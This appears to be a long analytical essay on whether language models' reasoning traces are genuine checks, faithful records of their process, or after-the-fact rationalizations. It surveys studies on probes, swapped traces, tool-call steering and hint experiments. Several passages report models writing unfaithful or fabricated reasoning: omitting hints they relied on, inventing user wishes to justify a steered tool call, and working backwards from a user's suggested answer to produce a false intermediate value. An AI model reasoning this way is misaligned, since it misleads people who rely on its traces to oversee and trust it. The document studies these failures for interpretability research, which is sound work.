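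The second premise is doubtful because Scalena and colleagues find the boundary by looking back from the model's final answer. Suppose the model had settled on 53 at line 4, and the second count in line 5 had then changed the answer to 47. The 53 would count as a passing guess, and the jump in confidence in 47 would put the boundary at line 5. A check that overturns an answer therefore always counts as text before commitment, and only checks that agreed with the answer come after it. The method would find that checks after commitment change nothing even if checking often changed answers.

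The picture is less clear while the model is still writing. The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether it had reached its final guess. On one of the mathematics sets, stopping gpt-oss-20b the first time the probe predicted a final guess saved 39 per cent of the tokens and kept 89 per cent of the accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved only 26 per cent of the tokens but kept 98 per cent of the accuracy. Some of the text cut by the first rule must therefore have been useful, even though the probe had predicted that the model's guess was final.

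Forced answers also leave out plans, so they would not have shown the woman's decisions to count again after line 4 and to stop after line 5.

### How often a second look changes the answer

Starting from the first answer in a trace instead of the last avoids the problem of hindsight. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They had a language model mark each point where a trace reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the one before it. The two matched in over 90 per cent of cases, and changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2 per cent. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

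So second looks do sometimes work, but each correction takes a lot of checking. A low rate of correction doesn't show that the checks are empty, since a careful person who is usually right the first time will also find few mistakes. It looks more suspicious that Kang and colleagues found more rechecking on easy problems than on hard ones, where one would expect more mistakes. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes rechecks, which go over a result already obtained, from rethinks, which revise the approach, and reports that rechecks dominate on easier problems. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checking after a first answer rescued only five failed answers, all by correcting their formatting.

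If the extra text were checking, we might also expect more of it to mean fewer errors. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on biases in judgement, such as anchoring, where people make estimates too close to an irrelevant number they have just seen. Kraishan gave seven models 30 decision scenarios covering six biases, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. The limits on reasoning ranged from zero to 8,192 tokens. The bias score was the shift in the chosen option between the two versions, divided by the length of the scale.

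No model became reliably less biased as it wrote more. Anchoring appeared in every model, with an average score of 0.16 out of 1. But raising the token limit did little to lengthen the traces. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens with a limit of 8,192, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 118 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The study therefore covers fairly modest amounts of reasoning and does not support conclusions about traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

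Bias is also hard to check for. Someone whose estimate has drifted towards an irrelevant number can check every step and find nothing wrong, because the number affected a judgement rather than a calculation. Kraishan did find that telling the models to restate the numbers in the question lowered anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it. The effect was small, and with only five scenarios it fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the result suggests that what a model attends to may matter more here than how much it writes.

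### Adding up the column again

Ordinary rechecking of a sum is the hardest case for the argument about unchanged views. A shopkeeper adds a column of figures and gets £312, then adds it again from the bottom and gets the same total. Her belief about the total hasn't changed, and neither has anything she would tell you if you interrupted her. But the second addition was still a check, because she would have added the column a third time if it had come to £302.

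Her assistant also has to check a column. He runs his pen down the page, writes £312 under her £312 and adds a tick. His marks may be exactly like hers, but he and she would have acted differently if the first total had been wrong, and nobody could tell that from the two pages.

A third person is harder to classify. He does add the column again, but he is so sure of the first total that if he got £302 he would blame the second addition and write £312 anyway. Doing this once might be reasonable, and Harman's conservatism could even support it if the second addition was hasty. But if he would do it however often the figures disagreed, adding again could never change his total. He is reasoning, since he works out a second total, but he isn't checking the first.

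The two questions about the text after a boundary are whether the model is calculating anything as it writes and whether the result could have changed the answer. An unchanged answer doesn't settle either question.

### An experiment to tell checking from display

Researchers have to make the first total wrong to find out what the model would have done in that case. In the counting trace, they would first force an answer after line 4 to confirm that the model had settled on 47. They would then change the subtraction in line 4 to "53 − 6 = 46", delete line 5, confirm that the forced answer was now a confident 46, and let the model continue. A model that is checking would add 27, 14 and 6 again, get 47, see that it conflicts with 46 and go back. A model that is only displaying a check would write something that comes to 46, such as 27 + 13 + 6. If it wrote that the numbers come to 47 but still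 answered 46, it would be like the man who always trusts his first total.

The slip has to be one that the check can catch. Suppose the researchers had instead made line 4 say that there are 7 multiples of 15. The answer would again be 46. But a second count that reused the 7 would find 26 numbers divisible by 3 but not 5, 13 by 5 but not 3, and 7 by both. These add up to 46, so the model would have confirmed a wrong answer even though it checked its work properly.

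Models also change their answers by chance, so the researchers would need to let the same model continue many times from the correct line 4 as well. If it abandoned a wrong answer more often than a right one, that would be evidence of checking. They could also leave line 4 alone, make the second count come to 48, and see whether the model goes back to find the discrepancy. Some of the altered numbers in the test by Scalena and colleagues must have been of this kind, but their model had to answer immediately, so it couldn't investigate.

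Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this one in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They began a model's trace with an error such as "3 + 4 = 6", written by GPT-5 to fit the question, and let the model continue. On school word problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output corrected the error in the trace less than 6 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than any of them, corrected it 43 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the time on competition mathematics. So the same kind of sentence may be a real check in one model and a habit of style in another.

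Because the slip came at the start, before the model had settled on an answer, the experiment measures whether a model notices mistakes, not whether it would abandon an answer it had committed to. In 55 to 78 per cent of the word problems, the three R1-trained models carried the slip through to a wrong conclusion in the trace and then gave the user the right answer. This happened less than 2 per cent of the time on traces with no planted slip. Phan and colleagues found that the mismatch persisted on newly written problems, which the models could not have memorized, and when they hid the question and left only the faulty trace.

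A forced answer would miss such a correction, because the model has to give a result immediately, without the worked explanation in which it might fix the mistake. Anyone running the experiment on the counting trace would therefore have to let the model write its full final answer. Otherwise, a model that ended its trace at 46 and then told the user 47 would appear never to have detected the mistake.

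## The trace as a record of the process

Some of the models that Phan and colleagues studied ended a trace with a wrong total and then gave the user the right one. Anyone who read such a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer would have been misled, at least about the last step. The text of a trace can be related to the process in several ways, and whether it should be read as a record depends on which relation holds.

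### Part, report and by-product

The woman with the counting problem writes 33 and 20 on scrap paper so she can add them. These figures are part of her reasoning, because if someone changed the 20 to 25 while she was looking away, she would get a different total.

If the secretary of a meeting altered the minutes that evening, what happened at the meeting would not change, but the minutes would be false.

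When a man hums while adding up a bill, the humming is a by-product that doesn't help him add and isn't about the bill.

The same text can be both part of a process and a report of it. The woman used the line "33 + 20 = 53", and if she did the sum that way, the line is also a true account of one step. Researchers can test whether a line of a trace is part of the process by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. To test whether the line is a true report, they need independent evidence of what the model did, which is much harder to get.

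Few lines in a trace are explicit reports of the model's process. "There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100" is about integers, whereas "I counted them twice" is about the writer. People still tend to take the first kind of line as a sign that the model counted the multiples at that point, so it works as an implicit report.

### The whiteboard

A written token can become part of the process because every later run takes it as input. If finding the 6 multiples of 15 uses up most of what the model can compute in one run, the model can write the 6 and subtract it from 53 in the next run.

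Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered. In each interval they can read the board, do some work in their head, and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, leave out the work that led to them, and perhaps use abbreviations that nobody else would understand.

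In symbols, the loop that produces a trace is

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where Sₖ is the text after k runs, M is the model and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Levy and colleagues call the growing text an externalized computational state. A state is whatever a process needs in order to continue, like the position of the pieces in a game of draughts. The players can carry on from the position alone, and many different games could have led to it. In the same way, "53 − 6" leads to 47 however the model got the 6.

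Their main example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and turn up in many counting problems. To get the next number, you multiply each number in the list by the one in the same position in the reversed list and add up the products, so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes down each number and reads the list to compute the next one needs every number on the list. Yet Levy and colleagues think it would be odd to call 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 an explanation of how the program got 42, since none of the multiplications appear. Another program might compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. A third might add 10 to each number when it writes and subtract 10 when it reads, leaving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

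The plain list is a poor explanation but a decent record, because the program did compute those numbers in that order. Only the list with 10 added would give a reader false beliefs. So the example is most worrying if models use words in a private sense. Levy and colleagues' paper is conceptual and reports no experiment showing that they usually do. It cites evidence that models can embed information in text in ways people can't see. But it also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary language, so it may be easiest for them to store results in words with their ordinary meanings.

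Levy and colleagues also write that only the tokens persist between runs, because software could always recompute the stored activations from them. That is correct, but the tokens include the user's question. A model might work out the answer from the question alone every time, in which case the trace would be part of the state without contributing to the answer. The loop allows a trace to be part of the process, but only experiments can show whether a particular trace is.

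### From use to record

Suppose experiments do show that a model uses its trace. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The model uses the text in reaching its answer.
2. If a process uses a text, the text is a record of the process.
3. So the trace is a record of how the model reached its answer.

Students sometimes remember the order of the planets with the sentence "My very educated mother just served us noodles". They use only its initials, and its meaning plays no part in their reasoning. Premise 2 is plausible only for a text that the process uses for its meaning.

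A text can be useful without meaning anything. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told the magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. Levy and colleagues note that each additional token, whatever it is, slightly increases what a model can compute in one run, so even dots can help. The New York University result predates the first reasoning models. It shows that a model can benefit from meaningless tokens, but it is not evidence that current models use their traces this way.

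Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained small models to find paths through mazes, giving them a standard search algorithm's trace for each training maze (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). When the group gave every maze the trace for a different maze, the models still found paths with high accuracy, which dipped only when the group mixed correct and swapped traces. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern may matter more than what the pattern means. But their account of the maze models includes no comparison with models trained without traces, so the swapped traces may have helped or may merely have done no harm.

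### Arithmetic with the wrong working

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including Kambhampati, made that comparison for arithmetic in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used artificial word problems, such as finding how many organs there are in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees. A program generates each problem along with the quantities each step should use, so it can also check a trace line by line. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means numbers start again from 0 after 22.

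The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters each on problems needing up to 15 operations. The models differed only in the working they learned from. One learned from correct working, one from working for other problems, and one from the answers alone. For others, they scrambled the words in the opening sentences of each piece of working and left the rest intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

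| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100 | 99 | 83 | 58 |
| First 10 per cent of sentences scrambled | 100 | 99 | 84 | 60 |
| First 30 per cent of sentences scrambled | 99 | 75 | 44 | 28 |
| Working from another problem | 82 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| No working | 88 | 25 | 18 | 18 |

The model with swapped working answered 82 per cent of the familiar problems correctly, although every trace it wrote belonged to some other problem. The last row suggests that it wasn't using the text at all, since the model that wrote no working did slightly better. Most of the swapped model's success came on short problems, which it could evidently solve without help from the trace. On longer ones it did little better than a program that always answers 0, which would score about 15 per cent. Puduppully and colleagues call its traces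 pure ritual, and they are a good example of a by-product.

The last row also gives a rough idea of when a trace has to be part of the process. At 20 operations, a model of this size gets 18 per cent right without written steps and 83 per cent with correct ones, so the steps must be contributing. On the short problems the model may not need the steps but may still use them, just as a person who could add 33 and 20 in her head may add them on paper.

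The scrambled traces are a better counterexample to premise 2. None of them passed the checker, yet the model with 30 per cent of its sentences scrambled got 75 per cent right at 15 operations, three times the score without working. So a text that isn't a valid derivation can still improve a model's score. But the scrambled block still contained the right names and numbers, and the sentences after it were in good order. With half of the sentences scrambled, the score at 20 operations fell to 18 per cent, the same as with no working, so on longer problems these models seem to need some of the text to make sense.

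Even the model trained only on correct working wrote faulty traces when the problems were longer than any it had seen. Of its correct answers, 0.5 per cent came with an invalid trace at 15 operations and 32 per cent at 23 operations. About half of those invalid traces had no mistakes in arithmetic or notation, and the checker caught them only because a step used the wrong quantity. For instance, one problem has 21 manatees in each marsh and 21 salivary glands in each manatee, so a trace that added the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would get the right total by luck.

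An invalid trace can still be an accurate record. If a student adds the wrong pair of numbers and happens to get the right total, her scrap paper is a bad argument but an exact record of what she did. Similarly, a model may have used the wrong quantity that appears in its trace. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure whether the traces matched the computation. They allow that a model may reason usefully internally while writing an invalid trace, and they warn against extrapolating from such small models to the leading commercial ones. The swapped working is more clearly a false record, because text about another problem can't accurately describe how the model solved this one.

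### Which steps mattered

A trace can accurately record a model's reasoning without making clear which steps mattered to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked whether readers can identify those steps.

To measure a step's importance, they had the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The step's *advantage* is the proportion after it minus the proportion before it. For example, if 30 of 50 continuations from the end of line 2 in the counting trace end in 47, and 48 of 50 from the end of line 3 do, the advantage of line 3 is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36.

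In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote two steps that raised the possibility of an error in almost the same words. The first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second identified a wrong sign in the position of one point and raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent. Steps with a clear effect were rare, at about 2 in 100 for the smallest model with its thinking mode off.

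Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best of these models scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models the researchers trained for the task did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the half per cent of steps these models rated most important, 55 to 60 per cent really were important. On traces that ended in a right answer, the figure was 8 to 16 per cent.

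This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find the decisive step by reading the traces. It doesn't make the traces false, because including a doubt in a trace doesn't imply that the doubt mattered.

As Du and colleagues discuss, a step can be indispensable and still have an advantage of zero. If the model would always write that there are 33 multiples of 3, continuations from before that line do as well as continuations from after it, because they all include the line. So a low score shows only that the step didn't change the likely outcome, and the model may still have used it.

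The same limit affects their finding about thinking mode. With thinking mode on, 61 per cent of the smallest model's responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards, up from 24 per cent without it. Du and colleagues describe the problems in these cases as effectively solved before the response begins. But the model could write as much as it needed in every continuation, so the figure is no evidence of what it could do without written steps.

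In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar result with large open models. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of them barely reduced performance.

### Reasoning before each action

The clearest evidence that a model can use the meaning of its trace comes from agents, models that issue commands and see the results. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a small file system with three log files and a report. Each agent had to move the unlocked log files to an archive and never touch a locked file. The agent occasionally received a notice that a particular file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now on or off. It could work this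 out from earlier events, which always stayed in its prompt.

When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before each command, about 2 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 23 per cent when it had to act immediately. Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns made almost no difference over eight turns, but over sixteen turns it raised the violation rate from 1.7 to 4.6 per cent.

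Agents can use notes to work through a problem or to store results. In this task they gained mostly from the working, and old results could do harm. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases in which an earlier note correctly stated that a file was unlocked, and a switch then locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted immediately, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if it still had its notes and in 10 if it did not. The note accurately recorded the model's earlier conclusion, and the model erred by relying on it. When the model kept its notes but reasoned again before the command, it moved the locked file in 21 cases instead of 31.

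The content of the reasoning mattered too. On 400 saved decisions, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in about half of its attempts when it wrote no reasoning. The rate was still 47 per cent with one dot for each token of its reasoning, but fell to 6 per cent with the reasoning itself. So dots don't always work in place of words, even though they did in 2024.

Mouseli and Moayedi also transplanted Qwen3-8B's reasoning between the two histories in each of 114 pairs, which differed only in whether one file had started out locked. The model never moved the locked file when it had the reasoning it wrote for that history, but it did so in 43 pairs when given the reasoning it wrote for the history with the file unlocked. When they changed only the sentences about the lock, the move changed in just one pair, so the model seems to have followed the plan and conclusions of the trace as a whole.

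Here the model does use the meaning of the text, but the trace is still only partly a record of the process. The agent acted on transplanted reasoning that did not describe its own history, as someone might follow instructions from a colleague who had a different file in mind. An ordinary trace from such an agent is good evidence of how it got from its plan to its command, but weaker evidence of how it arrived at the plan, which Mouseli and Moayedi say their experiments do not reveal.

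The findings also come from one small environment and two models by the same developer. Qwen3.5-9B followed transplanted reasoning in 41 of 104 pairs when the lock had never changed, but hardly at all when a notice had announced a switch.

### Whether to call it reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling these texts "reasoning traces" or "thinking" because the terms create false trust and lead research in unpromising directions. In one of their studies, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. In another, long and meandering traces from DeepSeek-R1 worked best for training a smaller model, but people found them the hardest to interpret. If the most useful traces for training are also the hardest to interpret, we can't assume that a readable trace is readable because it shows how the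 model works.

DeepSeek reported an "aha" in R1's traces. A person may say "aha" because something has just changed in her mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, and that its next run differs from the last only by one added word. Their argument is too quick, because the run that writes "aha" computes its activations from the whole text, and those activations may already point to a different answer. Boppana and colleagues found some signs of such a change on easy questions, but not on hard ones.

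Kambhampati and colleagues conclude less than their title suggests. They allow that a trace may sometimes have a meaning that people can interpret, but deny that it must, and they suspect that any match with the model's computation is a coincidence caused by imitating human writing. In the agent experiments, changing the meaning of the reasoning changed the command. This counts against the idea that the meaning generally has no effect, but it doesn't show that the text matches the model's computation. Until there is more than circumstantial evidence of such a match, Kambhampati and colleagues advise people to check the solution itself. This is good advice for a proof, but harder to follow when a model gives an opinion.

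Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this kind of criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that he would put "scientific" in big air quotes when describing critical papers from the previous summer. Researchers at Apple had reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under fairly simple conditions. Bubeck called those results wrong, attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

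That reply concerns which problems a model can solve, but a model could solve every one of Apple's puzzles and still write traces that misrepresent how it did so. Bubeck's general point also applies to the swapped-trace experiments. A model of 124 million parameters, trained only on one kind of arithmetic problem, may use its trace quite differently from a commercial system trained on much of the internet, so it is unclear whether the results carry over. To find out, independent researchers would need raw traces and activations from the newest systems, and OpenAI releases neither. The objection to premise 2 doesn't depend on the model's age, because in any system a text can be useful without being a record of the process.

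### Incomplete and false records

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that traces can be misleading and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that some of the evidence against traces comes from treating incomplete traces as unfaithful. One common test counts a trace as unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. They found that many traces that fail this test pass other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models.

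Line 1 of the counting trace leaves out how the model got 33, so it is incomplete. If line 5 had read "I listed all 47 numbers and counted them" when the model had not done so, it would be false. Every readable trace is incomplete, because a model computes thousands of numbers for each token and no text of reasonable length could describe them all. Levy and colleagues add that a model can describe its work only in the text it is also using to do that work. What it needs for the next step may differ from what a reader most wants to know.

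An incomplete record is still useful for some purposes. If an accurate trace mentions the multiples of 15, the reader can conclude that the model considered them, but the reader can't conclude that the model didn't consider something because the trace omits it. Ruling out every other influence on the answer would require a complete record, and no trace is complete.

Omissions can mislead as badly as false statements. Suppose the club's committee chooses a builder because he is the chairman's cousin, and the minutes mention only his low price and good references. Every sentence in the minutes may be true, but a member who reads them to find out why the builder got the job will come away with the wrong reason.

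## The trace as a justification for an answer already chosen

If the committee had settled on the chairman's cousin before anyone looked at a price, its minutes are a rationalization. A text counts as one when three things are true of it:

- The writer had fixed on the answer before writing the steps.
- The answer explains why the writer wrote these steps and not others.
- The text presents the steps as the route to the answer.

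The committee chose the cousin first, then looked for points in his favour and wrote the minutes as if they had chosen him by comparing prices and references.

A text that lacks even one of these features is something else. Suppose the secretary hasn't heard about the choice, compares five quotations, and recommends the same man. The committee chose him before she wrote her report, but its decision didn't influence what she wrote, so her comparison is genuine. A barrister's closing speech starts from the verdict she wants, which determines what she mentions, but jurors don't take the speech as an account of how she came to think her client innocent.

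An answer is fixed if the reasoner would have kept it even after failing to find grounds for it. Suppose the woman's sister tells her that the answer to the counting problem is 47, and she looks for a calculation that gives 47. Mathematicians often work this way with conjectures. If she would question her sister's answer after finding that every calculation gives 46, then 47 was only a guess, not a fixed answer.

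Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model generates it after the conclusion has been established, and they add that such reasoning can still be faithful. Text that a model writes after settling on an answer is therefore post-hoc in their sense, even when it really checks that answer.

### Choosing whether to use a tool

Many models can call tools, which are programs that look up the weather, search a database or do a calculation. The model has to choose between calling a tool and replying directly. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether reasoning models make this choice before or after they write about it. They studied two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each item is a user's request with a list of tools, and sometimes none of them fits.

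They trained simple probes to predict the choice at nine points, from just before the trace begins to the first token after it ends. They scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random request that led to a tool call above a random one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Before the model had written any of the trace, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

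To find out whether this early signal affects the choice, they altered it. They averaged the activations just before the trace over requests that led to a tool call (μ₊) and over requests that didn't (μ₋), and took the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then added a multiple of v to the model's activations to push it towards or away from calling a tool. According to the abstract, this flipped the choice in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings, with the trace on, the range was 11 to 79 per cent. Adding a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task did not flip any choices.

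In one example, a user types "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without the push, Qwen3-4B writes that it has no function for playing music and tells the user so. With the push, it writes that the request is about music rather than volume, then that the user may be asking to play the song with the volume tool, and finally that the correct action is to set the volume to 100.

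Two other language models compared the pushed responses with the normal ones and sorted them into six types. They agreed on 161 flips towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, as in the Baby Shark trace, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

Traces looked different when the push was away from a tool call. Of the 88 flips on which the judges agreed, 61 showed a lot of extra hedging or visible wavering. For example, Qwen3-4B would normally search at once when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Under the push, it wrote at length about whether the city needed a state after it, then asked the user for more details.

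In the flips towards a tool call, nothing in the request suggests that the user wanted the volume at 100. This invented support is good evidence that the coming action explains the steps. The text also presents the steps as leading to the action. It is much less clear whether the model had settled on the action before it wrote them.

### Decided first, then thought?

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode action choices before they begin to deliberate in text. A probe can predict the choice from activations just before the trace, but this doesn't show that the model has already chosen. Those activations carry information about the request, and a person who saw only the request and the list of tools could often predict what a competent model would do. The probe may therefore be detecting the grounds for the choice rather than the choice itself.

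The AUROC also dips about 5 per cent of the way through the trace and returns almost to 1 by the end. The dip may mean little, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each point, and a few words into a trace the activations may mostly represent those words. Still, a probe ought to be able to read a settled decision throughout the trace. The prediction before the trace matched the prediction at the end over 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, where the early signal pointed to the wrong action, the model may have changed its view or the early probe may have been mistaken.

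An early signal that is usually right may therefore be only a leaning. The obvious test is to steer the model just before the trace, stop, and see whether the flipped choice lasts through the writing. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so their experiment reveals little about whether the model had already settled on an answer before the trace began.

Their comparison with the trace switched off is even harder to reconcile with an early decision. It covers only Qwen3-4B, because they could not switch off GLM-Z1-9B's trace. The table shows the percentage of choices that flipped under the strongest push.

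| Benchmark and direction of push | With a trace | Without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a tool call | 49 | 18 |
| When2Call, towards a tool call | 62 | 29 |
| BFCL, away from a tool call | 26 | 20 |
| BFCL, towards a tool call | 53 | 27 |

If the trace only defended a choice the model had already made, leaving it out should make little difference. But in three of the four rows, the push flipped roughly two to three times as many choices with a trace as without one. One reason may be that a long trace gives the push more tokens to act on. Another may be that each sentence favouring the volume tool becomes input to the next. Either way, the text seems to have helped cause the flips. These traces are bad reasoning under an outside influence, which is not quite the same as making up reasons for a settled choice.

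The researchers also caused the flips. In the ordinary Baby Shark trace, the model gives a true and sufficient reason for not calling a tool, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it chose for any other reason.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can also suggest an answer to a model by putting it in the question. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, before there were reasoning models, and found that a model could rely on a cue in the prompt that did not appear in its explanation.

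Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or invented data about the question that included the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the system and that the answer is A. Anthropic first checked that the models were using the hints, then counted how often the traces mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorized access message, the rate was 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

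The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than the others, so the omission wasn't just a matter of brevity. Leaving out the hint makes a trace incomplete, but doesn't by itself make it a rationalization. Traces that also argue for the hinted answer are stronger evidence of rationalization.

In a second experiment, the researchers used training to reward models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. They often wrote a false rationale instead. Anthropic describes a medical question about which of four things raises the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct and never mentions the hint.

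A model would probably not argue for fish unless something had pointed it to that answer, so the answer very probably explains the steps, even though the text presents the steps as leading to the answer. Comparing responses with and without a hint shows that the hint changed the answer, but not whether the model settled on it before the trace began or partway through. Anthropic also describes traces that favour the right option and then switch abruptly to the hinted one. These are not rationalizations, because they contain no grounds for the final answer.

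Anthropic says that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions may have been too easy to require a trace. How often a model mentions a hint also depends heavily on the hint. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6 per cent of cases but reported fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This may be because a hint gives the model something to write about only when it conflicts with the model's working.

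### Hints that work through the steps

An unmentioned hint can also affect the answer by affecting the steps. Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's influence takes this path. They used p, the probability a model gives to the hinted answer, and combined questions with traces in ways that would not normally occur:

direct effect = p(hinted question, old trace) − p(plain question, old trace)

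indirect effect = p(plain question, new trace) − p(plain question, old trace)

The model wrote the old trace without the hint, and the new trace with the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose p is 0.10 for the plain question with the old trace. Adding the hint while keeping the old trace raises p to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Instead pairing the plain question with the new trace raises p from 0.10 to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.50. In this invented example, most of the hint's influence would come through the steps.

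Zaman and Srivastava ran this on three small models and three sets of questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model on every question set. When the hint was an answer in a block of data, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect. The indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a black square beside the suggested option and earlier examples had always marked the right option with a square. They suggest that a hint that simply reveals the answer encourages rationalization, while a subtler hint can shape reasoning that actually leads to the answer.

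A juror who has heard a rumour about the defendant may give the prosecution's witnesses too much credit. She is biased, but she may still be undecided until the last witness, and the evidence she cites may be what convinced her. Another juror makes up his mind on the rumour alone and then collects evidence to cite. Only the second juror is rationalizing, although neither mentions the rumour.

The indirect effect does not reliably distinguish a trace that led to the answer from one that justifies an answer already chosen. A trace written only to defend option B would also raise the probability of B when researchers put it under the plain question, if it were at all persuasive or simply ended by naming B. The direct effect is more informative. A hint does not need new reasoning steps if it changes the answer while the old trace, which argues for another option, stays in place. This was the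 more common pattern with the blocks of data, which makes them the most likely source of rationalizations in this study.

One larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, behaved differently. When the answer appeared in a block of data, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the trace the model wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. The trace was therefore not a justification for that answer.

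### Yes to both questions

All these experiments add something unusual to the question or to the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for rationalization in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films, and asked each question in both directions. Someone who says yes to "Did the first film come out after the second?" should say no to "Did the second film come out after the first?"

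If a model says yes both times and gives reasons each time, at least one set of reasons supports a false answer. That could be an ordinary mistake, so the researchers counted a pair only if the model's answers to a whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points from an even split. A general preference for saying yes would then explain the answer better than the film dates would. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalization.

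Such pairs were rare among reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking, produced 2 (0.04 per cent), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 7 (0.14 per cent).

Such low rates suggest that a preference for the word "yes" or "no" rarely causes rationalization. But the method can't detect a model that settles on an answer early and keeps it when the question is reversed. For example, a model that assumed the more famous film was older, and then wrote reasons to match, would answer consistently and pass. Whether the model chose its answer before its reasons is also inferred from a pattern across answers, so in any single pair the model may simply have mistaken a date.

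### Working backwards from a hint

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest look at how a model's answer can determine the steps that appear to lead to it. The paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using circuit tracing, a method for following how one piece of information inside a model influences another.

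In one case, a user asked a model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned having worked it out and got 4. The model could not reliably calculate that cosine in the space available. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 is 4, and that the answer was 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's 4. The model was about to multiply by 5, so it used the number that would give 4.

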